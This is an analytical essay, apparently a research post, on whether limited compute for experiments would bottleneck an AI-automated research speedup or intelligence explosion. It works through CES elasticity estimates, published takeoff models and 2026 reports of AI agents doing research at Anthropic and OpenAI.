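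*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses even finer records, the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai. Final training took less than 4% of the compute, while designing and tuning the model took 71%. Total compute was about 40 times final-training compute for Moshi's main model, which was a new kind of system, but only 6.5 times for the fairly standard language model inside it. Labs seem to need many more experiments to try new ideas than to refine known ones.

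Compute is a poor guide to the number of experiments because a few large runs can use most of it. In the logs, 13% of Kyutai's runs used 89% of the compute, and 19 runs used 30%. Kyutai could have doubled the number of runs in the other 87% with about 11% more compute. When a lab gives its researchers more compute, most of it may therefore go to making a few runs larger.

### What small experiments can show

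Having fewer frontier-scale experiments is a serious problem only if smaller ones can't answer the same questions. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Most of the 36 needed little compute. About half used no more than training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about half used hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. The experiments that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed could do in about 45 hours. Nine needed hardly any FLOP, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and a short test can confirm this. Some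 of those nine still needed many chips at once.

The compute behind each innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding the nine innovations that needed hardly any. This is half as fast as the largest final runs grew. The table applies several growth rates to the lab in the opening example, where compute per researcher doubles each year.

| What sets the size of a useful experiment | Annual growth in size | Experiments per researcher after a year |
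|---|---|---|
| Nothing; a fixed size is enough | 1x | 2.0x |
| The best models since GPT-4 | At most 1.6x | At least 1.3x |
| Published pre-training innovations | 2.5x | 0.8x |
| The largest final runs | 5x | 0.4x |

If experiments double in size each year, the number per researcher stays constant. That growth rate lies within Barnett's confidence interval, so his data don't show whether the number is rising or falling. They do suggest that an estimated fall of 60% a year is too pessimistic for this kind of research.

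If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $2.2 million by the calculation above. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $2.3 million per employee on R&D compute, excluding final training runs. That would pay for the published experiments behind about one such innovation per employee per year.

But published experiments use only part of the compute that goes into research. Barnett counted only successful ideas, and only the work reported in the papers that introduced them. He left out failed attempts, most of the later tests on larger models, and everything that closed labs kept secret. He also measured the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed.

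Counting innovations also treats a minor refinement as equal to the Transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would give. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

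To find the rest, they trained Transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. At a typical large training budget of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP), the extrapolated gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers is a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

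Gundlach and colleagues infer that small experiments can miss important advances, because a scale-dependent improvement may look modest, or even harmful, until someone tests it on a large model. But the Transformer's inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and other researchers have estimated that it was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as the LSTM at around 10^19 FLOP. The small experiments greatly understated its eventual value but were still enough to identify the better design. The factor of 352 is an extrapolation from tiny models, so it also depends on small experiments being informative.

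The balance between model size and data is the better example of small experiments misleading people. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from runs on small models that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of data. Two years later, DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. Both approaches work about equally well at the sizes OpenAI tested, and the wrong one gives worse results only in larger models. By the time DeepMind reported its finding, developers had trained several large models on too little data.

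Later work traced that mistake to details of method that matter most in small models, so better small experiments might have prevented it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that small models have a bad reputation because researchers rarely tune their hyperparameters well enough. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step.

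The team used models of 4 million to 34 million parameters to predict the performance of models with up to 268 million. With only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no regular relation between size and performance. The relation was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. The choice of settings mattered much less for larger models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

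Such searches are practical because compute grows with the square of model size if data grows in proportion. One run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on where to put the layers that keep a Transformer's internal values in a stable range, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They reached the accepted answer with about 1,500 runs that together used as much compute as 4.6 runs at a billion parameters.

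They don't claim that small experiments can replace all large ones. Predictions held up for models about ten times as large, but became unreliable beyond that because small errors in the fitted curve grow. In the test case, one reasonable way of fitting the curves even implied that the wrong design would perform better at very large scale. Improvements are also often small. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that many of the improvements labs find are equivalent to about 1.2 times as much compute. A gain of that size lowers the reducible part of a model's error by only 1.7%, using the scaling exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and poor tuning could easily hide it.

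The method also works only when the training data stay the same. If the data change, a model with lower error on them isn't necessarily more capable, and small models are bad at many of the tasks that would show the difference in capability. This is a major limitation, because the stage of Olmo 3 that included most of the data-mixing work had one of the highest development shares, 97.5%.

Nobody has yet shown how much of recent progress depends on scale at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers the possibility that some of it does, but has too few frontier models of very different sizes to test this. The evidence best supports the view that small experiments are good for screening changes to a model's design, while work on data and the final checks before a large run need more compute.

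### What researchers say

Interviews show more directly, though less precisely, what holds researchers back. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked AI researchers which parts of their work AI might take over. They expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most thought that AI systems able to pass the engineering tests of the time would greatly speed up research. The interviews are now two years old and mainly of historical interest.

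Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked researchers what would happen if research labor became abundant. They expected the time and compute needed for experiments to remain a constraint, but thought AI could get many more insights from the same compute. Their guesses for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the current pace, and they stressed how uncertain they were.

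Eliminating bugs and stopping bad runs early, two of the savings they described, would help, but debugging and failed runs together took only 14% of Moshi's compute, according to Kyutai's logs. Avoiding all of it would free enough compute for 1.16 times as many useful experiments. A much larger gain would have to come from the 71% that went to design and tuning, by choosing experiments better or running smaller versions of them.

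Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to get better numbers, which is for labs to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling one input may be too small a change to distinguish the theories. In the CES function with equal weights, doubling researchers alone raises research effort by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if σ is 1, and 1.46 if σ is 2. Few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. Asking about a tenfold cut in compute would be more informative, because effort would fall to 18%, 32% or 43% of its earlier level for the same three values of σ.

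Any such survey would also have to specify which compute it counts, since labs now divide research compute between experiments and AI systems that write code. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been 1% or less at the start, and it could still be small. If it has reached 10%, a tenth of the compute that appears to be available for experiments is used for coding instead.

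## What theory says about adding researchers without adding compute

When AI systems do research, some of a lab's chips produce labor instead of running experiments. If those systems do 99 times as much work as the human staff, the lab has 100 times its former effective labor. With no new chips, its compute per unit of effective labor falls to 1% of the old level, or slightly less after subtracting the chips that run the AI systems.

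Automation would therefore reverse the trend in raw computing power per researcher. Computing power per employee has roughly doubled each year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at that pace a hundredfold drop would undo six to seven years of growth. However, the number of frontier-scale experiments per researcher may already be falling, in which case automation would speed up the decline. If that number fell by 60% a year, as in the earlier example, it would reach 1% of its initial level in five years even without automation.

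Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from years in which labs gained raw compute per employee. Using their estimates to predict the effects of automation means following the fitted curve in the opposite direction. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, similarly objects that economists' estimates from other industries often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten.

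### A hundred times the labor on the same chips

The CES function shows how much depends on σ. Set compute and labor to 1 and the weight γ to 0.5, so that compute takes half the budget of a company that minimizes its costs. Then multiply labor by 100 and leave compute alone:

- σ = 0.5: 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 2.0
- σ = 1: 100^0.5 = 10
- σ = 2.58: (0.5 + 0.5 × 100^0.612)^1.63 = 35

The highest value is Whitfill and Wu's main estimate for raw compute. The table extends the calculation to larger increases in labor.

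| σ | Research effort with 100x labor | With 1,000x | With 100,000x | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.5x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 6.0x | 10x | 20x | 32x |
| 0.91 | 7.7x | 18x | 66x | 1,024x |
| 1 | 10x | 32x | 316x | None |
| 2.58 | 35x | 330x | 32,000x | None |

For any σ below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labor can pass. If s is compute's share of the budget at the start, the ceiling is:

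s^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, this is 1 ÷ s. The less a lab relies on compute at the start, the more it can gain from extra labor. Forethought assumes a compute share of one half in its calculations, but compute was about 64% of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024, and 75% of MiniMax's combined spending on R&D compute and staff.

| Compute's initial share | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
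| 25% | 4.0x | 1,024x |
| 50% | 2.0x | 32x |
| 64% | 1.6x | 9.3x |
| 75% | 1.3x | 4.2x |

Compute's share matters most when σ is close to 1. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is 32x if compute's share is 50%, but about 9x if it is 64%, as at OpenAI. Budget shares are only a rough guide to the right number, because unrecorded stock pay makes compute's share look too large and a chip shortage makes it look too small.

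### When progress would sustain itself

More research effort speeds up progress once. For an explosion, better algorithms have to produce enough extra research effort to make the next improvement come faster still. Whitfill and Wu describe this with a growth equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of a lab's algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it rises, θ is a constant, and F is research effort, given by the CES function. The AI labor in F is proportional to A because better algorithms let the same inference chips run more copies of an AI researcher.

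The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas. If φ is 1, the same effort always improves algorithms by the same percentage per year. If it is below 1, each further percentage point takes more effort because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel. At λ = 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress 1.6 times as fast.

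Once AI systems do nearly all the work, whether an explosion can happen with a fixed stock of chips depends on how F grows with A. If σ is above 1, labor can replace compute and F eventually grows in proportion to A. If σ is exactly 1, F grows only as A^(1−γ). If σ is below 1, F stops growing at its ceiling. The last column shows the outcome for an example with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5.

| σ | Condition for an explosion | Growth rate of A after each doubling of A |
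|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.15x |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.90x |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.71x |

The example meets only the first condition, so with ideas equally hard to find, it produces an explosion at σ = 2.58 and a slowdown at σ = 1. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because then even a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors that the equivalent exponent is well below 1.

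Researchers often combine the two exponents into a return to research, r = λ ÷ (1−φ). The conditions are then r > 1 if σ is above 1, and r > 1 ÷ (1−γ) if σ is 1. When σ is 1, r would have to exceed 2 if the compute share, γ, is one half, and 2.8 if it is 64%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists central estimates of r from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, so none would meet the condition at either share. The comparison is rough because the estimates use different measures of research inputs.

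Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback from AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns. They put the return to software research between 1 and 4, and assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is 1. Davidson later wrote that returns look comfortably high enough if σ is 1, but that 1 is probably a bit too high.

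The sharp dividing line at σ = 1 can mislead, because an acceleration that eventually stops could still be enormous. At σ = 0.91, Whitfill and Wu's condition rules out an explosion unless φ exceeds 1, yet research effort could still rise up to 1,024-fold. With λ = 0.7, that would make progress up to 128 times as fast at a given level of algorithms.

### The case for a bottleneck and the replies

The argument for a compute bottleneck starts from the premise that machine learning is an experimental science. A million AI researchers could propose changes to a model in an afternoon, but they would still have to train models to find out which changes work. They could cut waste from the experiments, but only once. After that, each new idea would take more experiments to find than the last, and they would have to run them on the same chips.

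Epoch AI researchers quantified this argument using the σ of 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval estimated for American manufacturing. They concluded that a software-only explosion would stop after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Davidson reconstructs the calculation as a ceiling of about 6x on the speed of progress. He thinks ceilings below 10x are implausible and expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1. Even so, he gives only a 10–40% chance that an explosion could happen, defining it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

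One of his replies is that economists' estimates of σ describe what happens when a company adds workers of the same quality, whereas better researchers choose better experiments. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of 6. If better researchers count only as more labor, that exceeds the ceiling at σ = 0.5 and, narrowly, the one at σ = 0.71. So either the guess is too high or better researchers can make up for a shortage of compute in a way that more researchers can't. Eight guesses are little evidence, though, and they don't cover researchers better than the best humans. There is also a limit to how well anyone can choose experiments, because researchers run them to find out which ideas work.

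AI researchers might also learn more from smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's version with frontier-scale experiments, this would raise x, the factor for extrapolating from small runs. They hold x constant, but a tenfold rise in it has the same effect as ten times the experiment compute. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 and 100 times the labor, research effort would then rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5/100), or about 18, compared with about 2 if x stayed constant.

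A low σ therefore establishes a bottleneck only if the AI researchers also cannot make small experiments more informative. The objection is that some improvements show their full value only at large scale, and that predictions from small runs become unreliable when extrapolated too far. Testing a new extrapolation method also requires some large runs. A tenfold gain in x may be possible, but the gain would have to keep growing to sustain an explosion.

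More efficient algorithms could provide that continuing growth. Davidson points out that an algorithm that needs half as much compute lets a lab run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Both inputs then grow with A:

F(A × experiment compute, A × AI labor) = A × F(experiment compute, AI labor)

The CES function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any σ. The condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1, even if compute and labor are strict complements. This reply is the most serious challenge to the bottleneck argument because an explosion remains possible when labor can't replace experiments.

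It fails if experiments have to be run at frontier scale, because better algorithms don't raise the number of frontier-scale experiments. A lab could avoid this limit by holding its best model's capability fixed for a while and using every efficiency gain to run more experiments. It would then learn a great deal about models of that capability, but perhaps less about how to build better ones. Efficiency in running AI researchers may also improve faster than efficiency in training. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two eventually limits the rate of progress.

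Davidson argues that frontier-scale experiments can't be essential, because their number has fallen over the past decade and algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. If research compute grew 3.8x a year from 2012 and the largest runs grew 4x to 5x a year, the number of such experiments fell by between 46% and 96% in twelve years. With σ near zero and a constant x, research effort should have fallen too, so the history is good evidence against that combination.

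It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.5, because the result depends on which input was scarce in 2012. Suppose experiments halved and labor grew a hundredfold. If compute's share was one half at the start, research effort would have stayed level. If the share was only 10%, effort would have risen 4.8-fold, and labor would have become much less useful by the end. A bottleneck could therefore have developed recently without being visible in the earlier record.

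Economists usually find higher values of σ over longer periods. Davidson adopts the economist Charles Jones's suggestion that this is because companies short of capital eventually invent ways of working that need less of it. Fast AI researchers might reorganize AI research in days or weeks, but they would need evidence that the new ways of working produce better models, and gathering it could take as long as the experiments do. Davidson's extreme case, in which countless AI systems simulate experiments by doing the arithmetic themselves, shows only that some substitution is possible in principle. Those systems would also run on chips, and would use them far less efficiently than the experiments they replaced.

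His last reply is that AI can improve in several ways, such as through better software around a model or training on data the model generates, and that only one of them needs to escape the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can fail. In their example, a model depends on two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one. If each process initially uses one unit of compute and AI makes its process 100 times as efficient, total compute falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency roughly doubles. The fast progress ends once the other process uses nearly all the compute. Some routes also have low limits. For example, software that uses chips at 50% of their potential can at most double its efficiency.

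### Slow corporations

Davidson's view that low ceilings are implausible is an intuition about conditions nobody has observed. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland proposed a thought experiment that starts from the easier question of how much a lab would lose if its researchers had less time. They compared three imaginary companies, each with a total of 10 million H100-years of compute.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
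|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median | Similar to today's labs | All among the world's best |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The slow company has a huge number of chips for its single week, but hardly any time to think about the results. Greenblatt and Lifland expected it to make at most about a tenth of the normal company's progress. The automated company stands for a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Its advantage over the normal company is at least as large as the normal company's over the slow one. If the normal company progresses ten times as fast as the slow one, they reason, the automated company should progress roughly ten times as fast as the normal one.

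This inference assumes that gains from labor don't flatten just above the level of today's labs, and the CES function shows how much it depends on that assumption. If we ignore quality, the normal company has 250 times as many person-years of labor as the slow one, and the automated company has 2,500 times as many as the normal one. The table gives each company's progress relative to the normal company, with equal weights and no penalty for parallel work.

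| σ | Slow company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/126 | 2.0x |
| 0.83 | 1/33 | 12x |
| 1 | 1/16 | 50x |
| 2.58 | 1/3 | 820x |

The guess that the slow company would make a tenth of the progress or less fits every row except the last, and it is compatible with automation speeding up research by a factor of 2 or 50. If anything, it is evidence against the high σ that would make an explosion easiest, because at σ = 2.58 the slow company could use its chips to replace most of the missing thought.

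Labs choose how much labor and compute to buy, which weakens one possible defense of the thought experiment, that it would be a strange coincidence if labor stopped mattering at exactly the number and speed of today's researchers. If extra researchers became nearly useless, a lab would hire fewer and rent more chips, and if it had more chips than its staff could use, it would do the opposite. A company that watches its costs should therefore end up near the point where both inputs matter but a large increase in either one alone brings much less. This fits the fact that labs pay very high salaries for talent while their researchers ask for more compute.

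The defense is weaker for raw compute, because the ratio of compute to labor has changed by several factors of ten since 2012. If σ were low, labs could have kept both inputs valuable only by shifting their spending heavily toward people as chips got cheaper, which they did not do. The number of frontier-scale experiments has changed much less relative to labor, so σ could still be low when that number is used in place of raw compute.

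Person-year totals also don't distinguish between faster researchers and more researchers. A one-day experiment seems to take seven weeks to a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person. Many such researchers could plan and analyze while they wait, but when each experiment depends on the result of the last, how long each run takes limits progress even if there are plenty of chips.

### How current models treat compute

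Models of AI-automated research disagree about which uses of compute to include, so their values of σ often describe different kinds of substitution.

| Model | Experiment compute | σ | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu | Included | 2.58 or about 0, between compute and labor | Explosion plausible at the first value, implausible at the second |
| Forethought | Included | 0.83 to 1, between compute and labor | 10–40% chance of an explosion |
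| Cunningham and colleagues | Included | None imposed | Feedback just over half as strong as an explosion needs |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Left out | 0.61, between research tasks | Explosion in 49% of simulations |

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a σ by asking how research responds to AI at the current mix of inputs. They treat human labor, experiment compute, and inference compute for AI researchers as separate inputs. If a company minimizes its costs, an input's share of R&D spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. Labs could therefore measure these effects from their budgets without knowing the full production function.

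Progress then sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The third is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on that index, which they put at 6.5. Each point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since the company launched its coding agent. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which falls short of 15% even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

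The 9% figure also depends on counting a gain in labor as an equal gain in total research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge is too generous. If labor is 36% of the research budget, quadrupling it multiplies total effort by 1.6 at σ = 1 and by 1.4 at σ = 0.5. The gain per point then falls to about 3% and 2%, respectively, far below the threshold.

They also calculate the response by multiplying inference compute's share of R&D spending by γ, which in their paper measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Estimates from 2023 imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. Even at the top of that range, inference compute would have to make up about half of a lab's R&D spending to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the estimates of γ out of date, so this is only an indication of how far the feedback might be from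 the threshold.

In this framework, σ determines whether an acceleration lasts. If a lab starts with equal shares of labor and compute and multiplies its labor by 100, another 1% of labor still adds 0.5% to research effort at σ = 1. It adds 0.94% at σ = 2.58, but only 0.01% at σ = 0.5. A lab with complementary inputs could therefore pass the threshold at first, then fall below it as AI labor became abundant. The lab's earlier budget would not help predict this, because the starting shares are the same in all three cases.

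Cunningham and colleagues also consider a shortage of compute for final training runs, which could stop the feedback even if experiments were unlimited. In an extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so capability can't exceed T² if T is fixed. They don't think this case is inevitable. Labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could look for different ones.

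Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability* takes a narrower approach, in which the inputs are human researchers and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Here σ measures how well output on one research task can substitute for output on another. Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires both capability progress, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency progress, which increases the work that each chip does on those tasks. With only efficiency progress, tasks that only humans can do hold research back, while capability progress alone spreads a fixed amount of AI labor over more and more tasks.

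Tasks that only humans can do also limit research output. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labor is unlimited, output can reach at most (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human staff could produce alone. At α = 90%, that limit is 10x if σ is 0 and about 370x if σ is 0.61. The 10x comes entirely from people concentrating on the remaining tenth of the tasks. They do the same when σ is 0.61, but the limit is higher because plentiful output on the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce output on the others.

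Tadepalli calculates the returns on efficiency and capability by dividing the growth of each by the growth of research staff. Both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The return on efficiency is only 1.07. With the other inputs at their central estimates, the return on capability is about 1.3 even at σ = 0, where tasks can't replace each other at all, and rises to 3.45 at σ = 0.61 and 7.9 at σ = 0.83. Learning the true σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for learning the rate of efficiency progress.

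These results don't show that the σ between compute and labor is unimportant. Tadepalli says that the model can't describe a shortage of experiments and that the 49% of simulations is not a probability. Including experiment compute could change the result. The paper mentions an alternative measure of research inputs that includes it and grows by 1.15 log units a year instead of 0.86. Dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by 1.15 gives a return of 0.80, which no longer passes the threshold. This correction covers only the past, when experiment compute was growing. If experiment compute stopped growing while AI labor multiplied, the lab could also run into the CES ceiling.

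In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a takeoff forecast that gives a large role to superhuman research taste, the ability to choose the right experiments. Tadepalli groups this forecast with models that combine all research into a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can match a brilliant one. In his own model, better taste only makes AI more efficient at a task it can already do, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by taste.

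How taste is modeled can matter as much as σ. If taste counts as extra labor, the ceiling applies to it, and a 25-fold speedup on fixed chips is possible only if σ is above about 0.82, assuming equal shares. If taste instead multiplies what a lab learns from each experiment, it makes both inputs more productive. A lab at its 2x ceiling with σ = 0.5 could then reach 25x if its AI researchers learned 12.5 times as much per experiment. Nobody has measured whether gains of that size are possible.

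*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) focuses on the first jump in speed after AI takes over research and on how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Davidson's 2023 work also included hardware research and rising spending on chips. Both would ease a compute bottleneck, but progress would then no longer come from software alone.

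The result also depends on how a lab divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers, which Tadepalli leaves to future research. Suppose a lab with negligible human labor divides its chips equally, and then AI researchers become 100 times as efficient. At σ = 0.5, the lab would do best to use 91% of its chips for experiments, which would raise research effort 3.3-fold, compared with 2-fold if it kept the equal split. At σ = 1, it would do best to keep the equal split. At σ = 2.58, it would do best to use almost all its chips to run AI researchers. If labs published how they divide their research compute as AI labor gets cheaper, the data could therefore provide evidence about σ from the period that matters.

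## Evidence from labs that use AI agents for research

No lab has published how it divides its chips between running experiments and running AI agents, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to report how much of their research work agents do. An agent is a model that carries out a task with many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. The two companies are adding research labor faster than they could hire people, so 2026 is a first test of the theory, though an uncontrolled one because their compute, staff and models all changed at the same time.

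### How much work the agents do

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Anthropic also rates how far Claude has taken over its R&D, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

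Claude led 26% of the work covered by Anthropic's index in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic calls the index a prototype and compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records.

Having Claude lead 26% of the work would not speed up research much by itself. Suppose this work used to take 26% of the R&D staff's hours, and supervising Claude now takes no time. If research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, staff who moved to the other 74% would get 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as much done. Any larger gain has to come from work that people and Claude still do together.

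The figures for code are much higher. Rai reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't define a contribution or disclose how much of the code is used without human changes. No outside party has verified the figures, and they help Anthropic market the coding agent it sells.

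OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

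Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Counting failures too, agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone. People also chose which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

### Compute per worker if agents count as staff

If each of the 30,000 agents counts as a worker alongside Anthropic's 5,300 employees, the $7.4 million of compute a year that Anthropic was buying per employee in the third quarter becomes $1.1 million per worker, or 15% as much. A year earlier, the company was buying $4.2 million per employee. Compute per employee therefore rose 1.8-fold, while compute per worker fell by almost three-quarters, unless Anthropic already had many agents in 2025.

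However, there is no good reason to treat one agent as equal to one employee. Agents can work all night, for example. If 30,000 of them run 168 hours a week, they work 24 times as many hours as 5,300 people who work 40. That is eight times OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, even though OpenAI divides by its research staff alone. Anthropic probably doesn't hand eight times as much work to agents, so the two companies must be counting differently. One may include agents that are waiting for a program to finish. Anthropic analyzed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If those were all the decisions its agents made, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average, which leaves plenty of time for waiting.

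Counting agents by how much they add to the staff's output makes more sense. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive in the second quarter. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model later estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The table shows how much the choice of measure matters if total compute stays the same.

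| How agents are counted | Labor relative to people alone | Compute per unit of labor, relative to compute per person |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's estimate of researchers' productivity | 2.5x | 40% |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays | 4.1x | 24% |
| One agent as one employee, at Anthropic | 6.7x | 15% |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their productivity | 12x | 8% |
| Agent-hours and a 40-hour human week, at Anthropic | 25x | 4% |

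If Kwa's estimate still held in August, each agent was worth about a quarter of an employee.

Agents also use compute that could otherwise run experiments. By the estimate above, Anthropic's internal use of Claude cost about $900 million in the third quarter. That is 14% of its compute for research and internal use, if those two uses still made up 66% of its total compute. Subtracting Claude's share would lower the table's 15% figure to 13%.

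At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 workdays, that is about $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI spent at least $3.2 million per employee on R&D compute in 2025, assuming it had about 3,300 staff. The median researcher's agents would therefore use about 5% of that amount, and the 90th-percentile researcher's agents more than half. Both percentages are too high, because serving a model costs less than customers pay and researchers have more compute than the average employee. Still, the heaviest users' agents may already take a noticeable amount of compute away from experiments.

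### From code to research

Kwa based his estimate on the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that agents help only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work is 1, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

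That result hardly depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5, researchers whose coding gets faster move most of their coding time to other work. For code output to rise eightfold, agents would then have to make coding 23 times as fast, which would free enough time for total output to rise by a factor of 2.75. At an elasticity of 2, total output would rise by a factor of 2.91.

Kwa settled on 2.5 because agents probably help less with the most important code. He also warns that AI may write more lines for the same purpose, and that people now ask for code they would not have bothered to write before. In an earlier METR trial, developers produced 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

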